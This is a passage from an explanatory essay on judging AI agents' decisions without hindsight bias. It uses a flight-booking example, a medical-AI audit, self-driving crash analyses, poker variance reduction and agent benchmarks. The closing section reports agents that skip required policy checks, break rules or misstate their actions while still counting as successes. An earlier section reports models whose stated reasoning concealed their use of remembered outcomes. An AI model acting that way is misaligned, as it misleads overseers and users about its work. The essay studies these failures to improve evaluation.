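where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible value of a single step, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much less each later step counts. If γ is 0.9 and each step is worth between 0 and 1, the error can be as large as 9 when N is 0, but no larger than about 1.1 when N is 20.

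This limit applies to consequences the rater hasn't seen. Those the rater has seen still depend partly on luck, and a longer wait gives more time for strikes and other chance events. In the flight case at p = 0.4, a rater who judges by a single simulated consequence will prefer the wrong fare 60% of the time, the same error rate as an answer key made from outcomes. Showing the rater many simulated consequences together, such as 100 in which the trip goes ahead in 60, might correct this.

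### Which later facts to show

People learned different kinds of facts after a decision in the shop study and in the research on outcome bias, so the results only seem to conflict. Buyers in the shop mostly learned information the chatbot already had, while the students who judged a gamble by where the roulette ball landed learned only how chance had turned out. Later facts improve people's judgement when they show that the AI withheld something or got it wrong, but are misleading when they show only luck.

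A rater judging Monday's booking should be told that the ticket was non-refundable, even if the user only found out on Friday, because the assistant knew this when it paid. The rater should also see a strike notice that the assistant could reasonably have opened, but not learn about a strike that the crew first announced on Wednesday.

An evaluator can measure both effects by randomly assigning raters to three files. One contains what the user saw on Monday. Another adds everything that the assistant had or could reasonably have obtained. The last also contains the outcome. The ratings might look like this:

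| What happened | User's view on Monday | With the assistant's information | With the outcome too |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant missed a notice, and the crew went on strike | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| The crew announced the strike on Wednesday | 8 | 8 | 5 |

In the missed-notice case, the rating falls five points when raters see what the assistant should have read, and one more when they learn about the strike. In the unforeseeable-strike case, the rating falls three points, all because of the outcome. An evaluator who compared only the user's view with the final rating would see drops of six and three points and blame the assistant in both cases.

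Someone still has to decide what the assistant should have checked before acting, including whether it should have opened the airline's notices before buying a non-refundable ticket. Users can say what they wanted and which risks they would have accepted, but most don't know what a competent booking agent checks.

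## Expert reconstruction of the decision

In expert reconstruction, people who do the task for a living work out what information was available when the AI made its decision and judge what a competent agent would have done at that point. The evaluator then compares their answer with what the AI did. For example, someone who books travel for a living can say whether a competent agent would have opened the airline's notices before buying a non-refundable ticket.

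### The procedure

For Monday's booking, an evaluator could take these steps:

1. Fix the decision time, here the payment at 10:14 on Monday.
2. Give several judges only evidence dated before that time, taken from the log.
3. Ask each judge, working alone, which actions were defensible and how likely the trip was to fall through. The judges don't yet know which ticket the assistant bought or what happened afterwards.
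4. Reveal the assistant's choice and compare it with their answers.
5. Settle any disagreements and record the verdict before telling anyone the outcome.

Judges should record their answers before learning that the assistant bought the cheap fare, because knowing this may lead them to look for reasons to attack or defend it. Asking which actions were defensible, rather than which was best, lets judges accept more than one when the options are close. When p is between 0.15 and 0.25, the worse fare costs the user at most 25 euros on average, and a judge could reasonably accept either. If the assistant did something that no judge listed, the judges should assess it at step 4, because an AI may find a good option that the experts missed.

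The evaluator should show the judges what was in the assistant's context and let them ask for anything else they would check before paying. The airline's strike notice shouldn't be handed over at the start, since that would prompt them to look for strikes. If four out of five judges ask for the notices page, a competent agent would probably have opened it. People who know they are taking part in a review may check more than they would at work, though, so each request should come with a short delay, such as a few minutes.

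### Replaying hospital admissions

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used much of this procedure to audit medical AI in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, calling their version ClinTraj. They replayed 300 cases: 96 cardiology admissions at a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 at a US centre, and 108 teaching cases from a public benchmark. At each of the 1,298 checkpoints in these cases, an AI system recommended tests, treatment and whether to discharge the patient, using only the evidence released by then. Seven systems worked through the Chinese hospital's cases, and four of them also did the others.

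A language model split each account of a hospital stay in the Chinese records into events, and gave each event an exact quotation and the day the information became knowable. About a third of the events had only an inferred date. The researchers released these on the latest plausible day, so that a dating mistake would reveal evidence too late rather than too early. They also hid the doctors' own assessments and plans, which the AI systems could otherwise have copied.

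The latest-plausible-day rule works well in a replay, because the AI makes a new decision from whatever information the researchers release. It is less neutral when judges review a decision that an AI has already made. Suppose the airline's strike notice has no date and could have gone up on Friday or on Tuesday. Under this rule the judges would not see it, and they would clear the assistant even if the notice was already up when it made its decision on Monday. An evaluator could show the notice to half of the judges and withhold it from the rest. If both halves reach the same verdict, the notice's date doesn't matter.

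A language model rated every decision for clinical validity and, separately, for potential harm on a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). No patient was treated on the advice, so potential harm meant what could foreseeably have happened if someone had followed it. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds also independently rated each decision in a sample of 300 trajectories, where a trajectory is one system's run through one case. The researchers used the median of the three ratings and sent wide disagreements to a senior physician.

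Of the Chinese hospital trajectories that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential harm, compared with 76.2% for the US admissions and 39.6% for the teaching cases. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its hospital trajectories, but 35.2% of those successes included a potentially harmful decision. As with the ticket that the assistant bought against instructions and the user was glad to have, a good outcome followed a flawed decision, so a reviewer who checked only the diagnosis would have passed all of these trajectories.

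The 55.2% refers to trajectories with at least one potentially harmful decision. Among individual decisions, between 23% and 29% were potentially harmful, depending on the stage of the stay. The 55.2% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 42.9% to 66.9%. Severe potential harm appeared in 11.3% of the trajectories with an acceptable diagnosis.

The most common failure was leaving out an urgent action, which accounted for 42% of the failures the physicians identified. Omissions are easy to miss when a reviewer reads only what the AI did, which is another reason to have judges write down what a competent agent would do before they see the AI's choice.

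In an appendix, Chen and colleagues tested what happens without staged evidence. At every checkpoint, they gave five systems the complete objective record of each hospital case, named the decision time, and asked for the decision at that time. A language model checked the answers and found that 51.2% explicitly relied on later evidence, or roughly 920 of the 1,805 decisions before the final checkpoint. Each piece of evidence also had a random code, and 52.8% of the answers cited the code of a later result. This count needed no judgement, because a system that cited a code had certainly used that result. The true share is probably higher, because a system can rely on a result without mentioning it.

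Access to the whole record barely changed the final diagnoses, which were acceptable in 77.8% of trajectories, compared with 77.4% under staged release. But the AI judge rated only 41.9% of the earlier decisions as defensible on the evidence of the time, compared with 69.7% under staged release. Scoring against the eventual diagnosis would have hidden this difference, because the systems with the whole record named that diagnosis early slightly more often. These systems were making decisions, not reviewing them, but a reviewer who receives Monday's file with Friday's messages in it faces the same temptation to use later evidence. Stating the decision time didn't prevent the problem, so the evaluator should remove the later material.

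### Should the judges have known the diagnosis?

ClinTraj gave its raters, including the AI judge, the patient's final diagnosis but withheld which system had made a decision, what evidence arrived later and what the doctors did next. Chen and colleagues argue that the diagnosis exposes risks that people missed during care. To limit hindsight, they told the AI judge to rate each decision on the evidence then available, to accept reasonable alternatives, not to penalize a missed diagnosis that the evidence didn't yet support, and to call a decision harmful only if there was a credible way it could harm that patient.

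These are sensible rules, but similar instructions hardly helped Fischhoff's students, and the anaesthetists studied by Caplan and colleagues judged the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent. Nobody in ClinTraj rated the same decisions without the diagnosis, so we don't know how knowing it affected the ratings. If knowing the diagnosis made judges equally harsh towards every system, the comparison between systems would still be valid, but the 55.2% figure would be too high.

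Knowing the diagnosis could also make judges too lenient. Suppose a patient's chest pain could initially have come from narrowed coronary arteries or a torn aorta, and the AI never considers the aorta. Given the evidence available, this omission is a serious risk whichever condition the patient has. But a judge who knows the cause was the coronary arteries, and asks whether the decision could have harmed this patient, may not penalize the omission. The guidance that physicians wrote for each disease partly prevents this by listing other conditions to consider, including problems with the aorta. The harm rating should still include every condition that the evidence left open, weighted by its probability.

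Judges could instead rate each decision without knowing the diagnosis, lock that rating, and rate the decision again after learning the diagnosis. In the second rating, they could add a risk they had overlooked only if they cited evidence dated before the decision. The evaluator would keep both ratings, because the difference between them mixes insight with hindsight. To separate the two, a new judge who doesn't know the diagnosis could assess whether the cited evidence deserved attention at the time.

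In the flight example, a judge who learns of the strike might point to a line about industrial action in the fare rules. The fresh judge would read the complete rules and mark every line that should have changed the purchase. If the fresh judge doesn't mark the line about industrial action, the assistant could reasonably have passed over it too.

### When experts disagree

Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In ClinTraj, kappa between the AI judge and the physicians' reference ratings was 0.54 for whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, but only 0.21 for whether a decision was potentially harmful. The clinicians didn't agree much with each other either. In a pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 decisions, and their kappa was 0.16 for harm and 0.28 for whether the decision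 contained any error.

The pilot may overstate the disagreement because it used only decisions that the AI judge had flagged as errors, and kappa tends to be low when most cases belong in the same category. But agreement was also weak among the annotators in the main study, where Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic, was 0.23 for harm.

A verdict from one expert is therefore poor evidence about one decision. If r is the reliability of a single judge, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k judges:

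reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.23, the average of three judges' ratings has a reliability of about 0.47, and the average of ten has a reliability of about 0.75. This assumes that the judges differ at random. If they differ because some apply a stricter standard, adding judges makes the average steadier but doesn't show which standard is right.

Judges could disagree about Monday's booking for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. If they differ over the chance of a cancellation, the evaluator can look up how often such flights were cancelled. If they differ over how much risk the user would accept, the evaluator may be able to settle it from Monday's answers. If they differ over whether an agent should open the notices page before every purchase, they disagree about professional standards, and the evaluator may have to report the disagreement as unresolved.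 Judges should therefore give reasons with their ratings. Chen and colleagues note that their clinicians differed over which omissions to count, how long a delay to allow and where moderate harm becomes severe.

ClinTraj referred a decision to a senior physician if the three harm ratings were at least two levels apart, if one annotator found the decision acceptable and another unacceptable, or if an annotator formally disputed a critical action. Under these rules, 23% of decisions were referred. Senior physicians also reviewed a random tenth of the rest and changed the verdict in 2% of those reviews. This low rate is reassuring, but the physicians could see the annotators' ratings, which may have influenced them.

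How an evaluator combines the estimates can decide the verdict. Suppose five experts put p at 0.1, 0.1, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.4. Their estimates of the decision error in buying the cheap fare are then 0, 0, 0, 25 and 100 euros, which average 25. But their probabilities average 0.2, the break-even point, where the error is zero. The 25-euro difference is the value of knowing on Monday which expert was right. If the experts are equally credible, the assistant had no way to know that, so zero is the fairer estimate of its error.

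Written reasons also make a verdict more useful to the AI. In another part of their study, Chen and colleagues replayed 150 trajectories from the first error. Telling the system only that its decision had been rejected resolved 24.8% of the errors by the next checkpoint, about the same as saying nothing. Explaining the problem and the right action resolved 73.6%. But a new, unrelated and potentially harmful problem followed within two checkpoints in 30.2% of the explained cases, compared with 19.7% after a rejection alone. This may be partly because systems kept following a correction after new evidence had made it out of date.

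### Reference drivers

An evaluator can also write down in advance how a competent agent behaves and calculate what that agent would have done. This is easiest for driverless cars, because their sensors record speeds and distances many times a second. The competent agent in this case is a reference driver, defined by assumptions about how quickly a competent person notices a hazard and how hard they brake.

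On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. In an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the engineering firm Exponent judged the Cruise car's first impact and its pullover separately.

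For the first impact, Exponent compared the time available with the time a human driver needs.

| Event | Time before the Cruise car's impact | Time to react | Time to brake | Total needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Nissan hits the pedestrian | 2.9 s | 2.0–3.0 s | 1.1–1.2 s | 3.1–4.2 s |
| She separates from the Nissan | 1.17 s | 2.0–3.0 s | 1.1–1.2 s | 3.1–4.2 s |
| She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 0.78 s | 1.1–1.6 s | 1.1–1.2 s | 2.2–2.8 s |

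The total exceeds the time available in every row, and Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably not have avoided the pedestrian. But in the top row the two times are close, and the result depends on treating the hazard as unexpected. With the reaction times Exponent used for expected hazards, a driver who responded to the Nissan's impact would have needed 2.2 to 2.8 of the 2.9 seconds available. Whether the hazard was unexpected is debatable, because the pedestrian had stopped in the Nissan's lane almost two seconds before it hit her.

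*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) disputes the claim that the impact was unavoidable. Exponent calculated that the car would have stopped in time if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, but it began 0.25 seconds before. The pedestrian landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, so the car would have had no time to recognise her before braking, which is a very demanding standard.

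Koopman's case is stronger for the seconds before that. The car's camera recorded the Nissan hitting her, which left about 2.1 seconds to start braking. Exponent still concluded that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's impact. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own braking figure, although the redacted parts of the analysis may explain it. Before the Nissan hit her, the car had accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted she would be gone before it arrived. Koopman considers this inconsistent with a California rule requiring drivers to slow down for pedestrians in a crosswalk.

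Koopman also objects that Exponent kept changing the standard of comparison. Exponent accepted the acceleration because a machine could be confident that the road would clear, excused the late braking because a human could not have reacted faster, and excused the failure to track the pedestrian because the software was limited. An evaluator who picks the reference agent after seeing each action can excuse almost anything, so the procedure should start with that choice.

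The pullover is much easier to judge. The car moved again about a twentieth of a second after stopping because its software had mistaken a frontal impact for a side collision, after which it would normally pull over. A map error also kept it from recognizing that it was already in an acceptable place to stop. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. One of the car's cameras showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, so the car had the evidence even though its software didn't identify it. Waiting would also have done little harm, since remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact.

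Cruise recalled the software because it could make the car try to pull over when it should have stayed still. The recall didn't address how the car drove before the impact. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, examined that separately when it investigated whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians.

The choice of decision time matters just as much in a more recent case. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Ramesh reported for the American Bazaar that, according to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company also cited a peer-reviewed model in which a fully attentive human driver would probably have hit the child at a higher speed.

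If the modelled driver starts at 17 mph, this comparison tests only the braking. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. That depends mainly on its speed before the child appeared.

The speed may have decided the outcome. When a car brakes equally hard over the same distance, the square of its speed falls by the same amount whatever speed it started from. Waymo's figures give

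17² − 6² = 253

A car travelling at 15 mph has only 15² = 225 to lose, so it would have stopped before reaching the child. This calculation is rough, because the published speeds are approximate and a slower car would have arrived a little later. It also doesn't prove that 17 mph was too fast. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the limit at that point was 25 mph, but a 15-mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. A model that takes the car's speed as given can't show whether a careful driver would have sped up.

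There was good reason to expect children, since the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. In its opening notice, NHTSA says the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. But the NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, says the child got out of one of the vehicles queued at a stop sign and crossed in front of it. A queue outside a school at drop-off time is a warning that car doors may open, so the reference driver should at least have the facts from the video.

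By 7 September 2026 the NTSB had not determined a probable cause, and NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reported, citing federal records, that this was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child. That count alone can't show whether either collision involved an error.

Because a computer can react faster than a person, a driverless car may do better than an attentive human driver and still make a decision error, meaning that it fell short of the best action given the information it had. Comparison with a human driver suits a city deciding whether to let driverless cars replace human drivers, while decision error suits engineers who want to know what the car could have done better.

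An evaluator could write a reference agent for bookings in the same way. It might open the airline's notices before any non-refundable purchase, estimate p from past cancellations, and buy the refundable fare when p is above 0.2. It could then review every booking, including those nobody regrets, with little extra effort. But the agent would be only as careful as the evaluator made it, so a company shouldn't be the only one to choose the agent that judges its product.

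### Can a language model replace the expert?

Expert review is slow and expensive, but a language model can review every decision. In ClinTraj, the AI judge rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially harmful, compared with 23.5% in the physicians' reference ratings. Together with the kappa of 0.21, these figures imply that the physicians agreed with only about a third of the judge's findings of potential harm, and that the judge missed more than a quarter of the decisions the physicians rated potentially harmful. Other models differed in severity. On a subset of trajectories with an acceptable diagnosis, GPT-6.1 Sol found a potentially harmful decision in 74.5%, compared with 98.0% for the main judge.

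An evaluator can correct such a judge's overall rate with a sample of expert reviews, as Chen and colleagues did. Suppose a model flags 500 of 1,000 bookings. Experts review 100 of the flagged bookings and find 34 errors, then review 100 of the others and find 13. Each reviewed booking stands for five, so the estimated total is

5 × 34 + 5 × 13 = 235 errors

This gives a fair estimate of how often the assistant errs. It doesn't show which of the 800 unreviewed bookings contain errors, so a user with a complaint still needs an expert to review their case.

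A language model may also know the outcome from its training. An evaluator might tell it to ignore everything that happened after the decision. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. The answers to 201 questions became known before any model's training data ended, and the answers to the other 276 became known only after every model's data ended.

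If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the gap. Accuracy is given as a Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. Human forecasters found the sets about equally hard, scoring 0.232 and 0.243 in the first two weeks after each question opened. Ordinary models still had a gap of 0.064, and models with extra training in reasoning had a gap of 0.086.

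Comparing two models on the same questions also suggests that they used remembered answers. On questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data extended to about the end of that quarter, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. The two scored about the same on questions whose answers neither could have seen.

Reading a model's reasoning would not have exposed the problem. When Li and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step under the instruction, more than 98% of the written reasoning did not mention later events. The gap remained and was larger for the reasoning models, at 0.097 compared with 0.067. One model gave a 4% chance that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, citing how rarely wars end within a year. That is a good argument, but nobody could tell from it whether the model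 also remembered the answer.

The instruction worked much better for obscure events. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars appear many times in the models' training data. A model reviewing an old booking would therefore be less able to ignore a strike that grounded a country's flights than one at a small regional airline.

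The newer models in Jhang's study did seem able to set an outcome aside, but that outcome was in the prompt. An evaluator can leave an outcome out of the prompt, but knowledge in the model's weights stays there. For a recent decision, the easy solution is to use a model that finished training before the outcome. If a model finished training before the crew announced the strike on Wednesday and has no web access, it can't know about the strike unless the file mentions it. Li and colleagues likewise recommend testing forecasts only on events that happened after the training data of every model involved.

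Reviewing a decision from several years ago would require an old model or a new one trained only on text written before the decision. Its training data would contain nothing about what happened next, and its review would reflect the professional standards of the time. But it would be trained on less text, so its reviews might be worse, and training a model for every decision date would be very expensive.

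The dates on the text are another weakness. A web page first published in 2022 may include a sentence added in 2024, so sorting pages by publication date would let later facts in. Developers also train models on example conversations after the main training, and examples that people or newer models write today can carry later knowledge too. A developer could test for such leaks as Li and colleagues did, by checking whether the model is suspiciously good at forecasting events just after its supposed cutoff.

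Even a perfectly date-limited model's training text differs from the information the assistant had. It may include an obscure forum post about the airline that no competent agent would have found, and it won't include the user's messages. The model needs the same dated file as a human judge and should base its verdict on that file.

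## Removing luck from the score

Evaluators who compare or train assistants often score them by results, and luck affects every result. To limit luck's effect on the score, they can score the choice by its expected value, rerun the decision many times, or subtract an estimate of the luck.

### Scoring the choice by its expected value

To score Monday's booking, the evaluator estimates p from the evidence available on Monday and calculates the decision error, D. If p = 0.4, D is 100 euros for buying the cheap fare.

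Scoring a mistake by its expected value requires far fewer bookings than averaging results. The same mistake can cost the user 400 euros or save 100, depending on luck, so an evaluator would need the results of about 92 similar bookings to estimate its average cost to within 50 euros with 95% confidence. With expected value, the evaluator can calculate that average cost, 100 euros, from one booking.

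Removing luck this way makes the score depend on p. If the evaluator puts p at 0.5 when the evidence supports 0.4, D comes out 50 euros too high, and scoring more bookings with the same mistake won't correct it. An evaluator who can only narrow p to between 0.3 and 0.5 should report that D lay between 50 and 150 euros.

The evaluator's probabilities can still be checked against results, as the assistant's can. If only 15% of the bookings the evaluator rated at p = 0.4 fall through, the scores based on that probability are wrong too.

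### Rerunning from a saved state

An evaluator can restore the assistant and its surroundings to the moment before the payment and rerun events many times, instead of calculating an average. The reruns average out chance in both the world and the assistant, which may choose differently each time.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used this method on agents doing office work for a simulated online shop. The same actions always had the same effects in the shop, so all the chance came from the agents. The researchers replayed each recorded run five times, each time restoring it to just before its first irreversible action, repeating that action, and letting the agent continue. Of 65 runs that had originally succeeded, only 41 succeeded again in at least four of the five reruns.

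Five reruns give a rough estimate. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed in fewer than four of five reruns about a quarter of the time, so some of the other 24 successes may have been more reliable than the reruns suggested. Even so, a single recorded success was weak evidence that the agent could do the task reliably.

Canale and Soulis also used reruns to measure what a different action would have achieved:

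effect of the new action = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The second term matters because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without help. Among 62 failed runs that rarely recovered on their own, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points by proposing one replacement action.

In the flight case, the evaluator would simulate many weeks and run both the cheap fare and the refundable fare through each one, so that a strike affects both. At p = 0.4, this takes a fifth as many reruns as giving each fare its own random weeks, because most of the variation comes from whether the trip goes ahead, and using the same weeks removes that variation from the comparison.

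The saved state has to include everything that affects what happens next, and it is easy to leave something out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Five copies of each state, restored with the same random seed, always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once they included it, every copy matched the original.

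An evaluator should check a restored copy against the original run, because copies can all share the same fault. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used a fixed program in place of a language model, and the final grade never changed, so their test doesn't show how much such faults distort the evaluation of real agents. Once the copy matches, the evaluator still has to draw new random numbers to remove luck, because otherwise every rerun would contain the same strike.

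Saving states can be quick. In *RippleCP* (2026), a study of coding agents, saving a checkpoint took 4.4 seconds on average and restoring one took 9.7. But those checkpoints did not include running processes or open tool sessions.

The larger problem is that nobody can return the real airline to its state on Monday. As *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) notes, a rerun of events in the physical world normally starts from a digital representation of them. Suppose the evaluator's simulator cancels 10% of trips when Monday's evidence supported 40%. The cheap fare was really 100 euros worse, but after 10,000 reruns it will look 50 euros better, give or take about 3, and more reruns will only narrow that margin.

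Successes can also come from the simulator rather than the agent. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) studied a customer-service benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. Occasionally the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried out the action. Some of these runs counted as successes.

### Subtracting luck, as in poker

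Poker researchers have a similar problem, because a weak player with good cards can beat a strong one for a long time. The program Claudico once played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days and lost by what professionals consider a huge margin, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, reduced this noise by correcting each result for the luck in it. The evaluator chooses a rough measure of how good each situation is for the player. Whenever chance intervenes, for instance when a card is dealt, the luck is the value of the new situation minus the average value of all the situations that could have followed:

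adjusted result = actual result − (value after the event − expected value before it)

The term in brackets has a mean of zero, like the luck term L in the split of regret, so subtracting it leaves the long-run average score unchanged. This holds even if the measure of value is poor, as long as the probabilities are right.

The flight case can show why. Suppose the assistant buys the cheap fare at p = 0.4, and the evaluator guesses, slightly wrongly, that the fare is worth 500 if the trip goes ahead and −300 if it doesn't.

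| | Trip goes ahead | Trip cannot go ahead | Average at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 600 | −400 | 200 |
| Evaluator's guess | 500 | −300 | 180 |
| Luck | 320 | −480 | 0 |
| Adjusted result | 280 | 80 | 200 |

The average is still the correct 200 euros, but the gap between a good and a bad result has shrunk from 1,000 euros to 200, so an evaluator would need only one twenty-fifth as many bookings to estimate the average equally well. With a perfect guess, every adjusted result would be 200 euros.

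Earlier methods corrected only for chance events such as the deal. AIVAT also treats a player's own random choices as luck if the evaluator knows the player's strategy. And it averages over the other cards the player might have held, since the opponent couldn't see them and would have acted the same way.

In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT cut the standard deviation of a hand's result by just over 68%, from about 26 chips to 8. That is a 90% reduction in variance, so a tenth as many hands give the same precision. Correcting only for the deal reduced the standard deviation by 18%. *PokerSkill* (2026), which tests language models at poker, reports that AIVAT reduced variance thirtyfold, making 5,000 hands as informative as about 150,000.

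Correcting for luck can reverse the conclusion drawn from a raw score. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports that the poker program Pluribus finished an experiment against human professionals with a loss, but that the AIVAT correction showed it was playing at a superhuman level.

Kim and Sandholm also show how to abuse the method. They fitted the measure of value to the Pluribus hands after the games were over, and could then "prove" with overwhelming statistical significance that each player had won and also that each had lost. They conclude that evaluators should choose the measure before they see the data. A company that chose its luck adjustment after seeing a quarter's bookings could likewise make either of two assistants look better.

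Poker is also easier to adjust for luck than bookings are, because the odds of drawing a card are known. If the evaluator in the example had used p = 0.1 when the real chance was 0.4, the adjusted results would average 440 euros instead of 200. AIVAT's average stays correct even if its measure of value is wrong, but all three methods need the right probabilities.

### How much one failure should count

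An evaluator without good probabilities or a log may have to learn something from the bare result. Suppose the evaluator is 80% sure that an agent is careful. Careful agents fail 10% of the time and careless ones 40%. After one failure, Bayes' rule gives

chance that the agent is careful = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.5

That is a large drop, but it doesn't settle the question. A second failure would lower the chance to 0.2. A success is weaker evidence because both kinds of agent usually succeed, so it takes four successes after one failure to bring the chance back above 0.8.

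If an evaluator can already tell from the log whether the agent was careful, the failure gives no further evidence about that. An evaluator who knows the agent is careful starts with a probability of 1, and Bayes' rule keeps it at 1 after the failure. Counting the failure as well would make the verdict depend partly on luck.

An agent can use the same reasoning to decide how much to learn from its own failures. Suppose its records show that one tool succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and another in 145 of 240. If the first tool fails once more, its success rate falls from 84.2% to 83.8%, which is still higher than the other's 60.4%, so the agent should keep using it.

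### Lessons written from a chance result

Those figures come from a sample task in *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki's study of 256 synthetic tasks with a better and a worse tool. Nakayashiki assigned the previous run a success or a failure regardless of which tool it used, so the quality of the decision did not affect the result.

A lesson written from a chance failure of the better tool led models to choose the worse one on the next run 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% after either an irrelevant note or a lesson written from a success. Every model saw the full record and knew how the previous run had ended, so the lesson gave it no new evidence.

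The lesson caused harm only when it came with news of the failure. When the same lesson followed news that the better tool had succeeded, models chose the worse tool in just 0.2% of runs. Nakayashiki can't tell whether the lesson's advice caused the harm or whether mentioning the failure twice was enough.

The lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points in the half of the tasks where the record included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and only this effect represents clear mistakes. The effect was 18.1 points in the other half, which had no such statement.

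Lucky successes had almost no effect on the models' later choices. After the worse tool happened to succeed, models chose it again in 0.4% of runs when given a lesson from that success and in 0.3% when given an irrelevant note. The study's main measure compares how much the previous result changed the choice with and without the lesson. It was 0.2 points (95% interval −0.1 to 0.5).

This doesn't prove that lucky successes are harmless. The models had hundreds of recorded runs showing that the tool was worse, and they read a single lesson once. An agent without that record, or with fifty such lessons in its memory, might behave differently. The instructions may also explain part of the contrast. After a failure, the lesson-writer had to say why the run had failed and how to prevent another failure, which presupposes that something was wrong with the decision.

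The 11.6% is an average over 11 models whose results differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a run with the better one, whether they read the standard lesson or the irrelevant note. In one lesson, Opus called a single failure "expected variance". The effect was small for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and larger for the other six models. The table shows how often those six chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance. With the irrelevant note, Qwen 3.8 Max did so in 4.3% of runs and the other five never did.

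| Model | Standard lesson | Neutral instruction | Lesson-writer told to judge the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% |

The last two columns show the attempted remedies, which lowered the average over all 11 models to 3.1% and 7.5% respectively. Neither clearly helped Mistral Large 4. Nakayashiki tested them only on uninformative failures, so they might also stop an agent from learning that a tool has really broken.

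A memory of past decisions can influence a model even if it contains no written lesson. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed models three past cases that closely resembled a refund or insurance request. Changing only the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by about 30 to 55 percentage points. The researchers chose requests that were close calls, where precedent should matter most. But if an agent wrongly approves such a refund and nobody notices, its memory will contain a precedent for approving similar ones.

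### Successes reached by breaking the rules

Training on outcomes has no record of past runs to correct for luck. In the flight case, a trip has a 90% chance of going ahead before anyone looks for a strike notice. An assistant that skips the free check and buys the cheap fare will have a satisfied user nine times out of ten. If training rewards only that satisfaction, it reinforces everything the assistant did, including skipping the check.

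Agents often succeed in this way on benchmarks. Cao and colleagues examined three models from 2025 on simulated airline and retail customer service, where the benchmark mainly checks the final state of a database. They counted a success as clean only if the agent had also followed company policy, respected the customer's wishes, answered the customer's questions, and accurately reported policies, data and its own actions.

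| Model | Retail: successes | Retail: clean successes | Airline: successes | Airline: clean successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes involved a violation. In retail, Mistral's model beat Kimi's on total successes but lost on successes without a violation. A language model flagged the violations. The researchers checked all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and confirmed about 94% of the violations, but they did not count violations that the language model might have missed. Their standard is also strict, since a single misstated rule disqualifies a run, just as a forbidden refund does.

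Studies that count only skipped checks find lower but still substantial rates. *PolicyGuide* (2026) measured the share of the agent's database changes in successful runs that were made without a check the policy required first. For an agent without safeguards, the share was 25.4% in airline tasks and 47.6% in retail tasks. A system that guided the agent through the whole procedure lowered these rates to 15.6% and 34.7%. Im cites a study by Rabinovich and colleagues with a lower range, 8% to 17% of changes in airline tasks.

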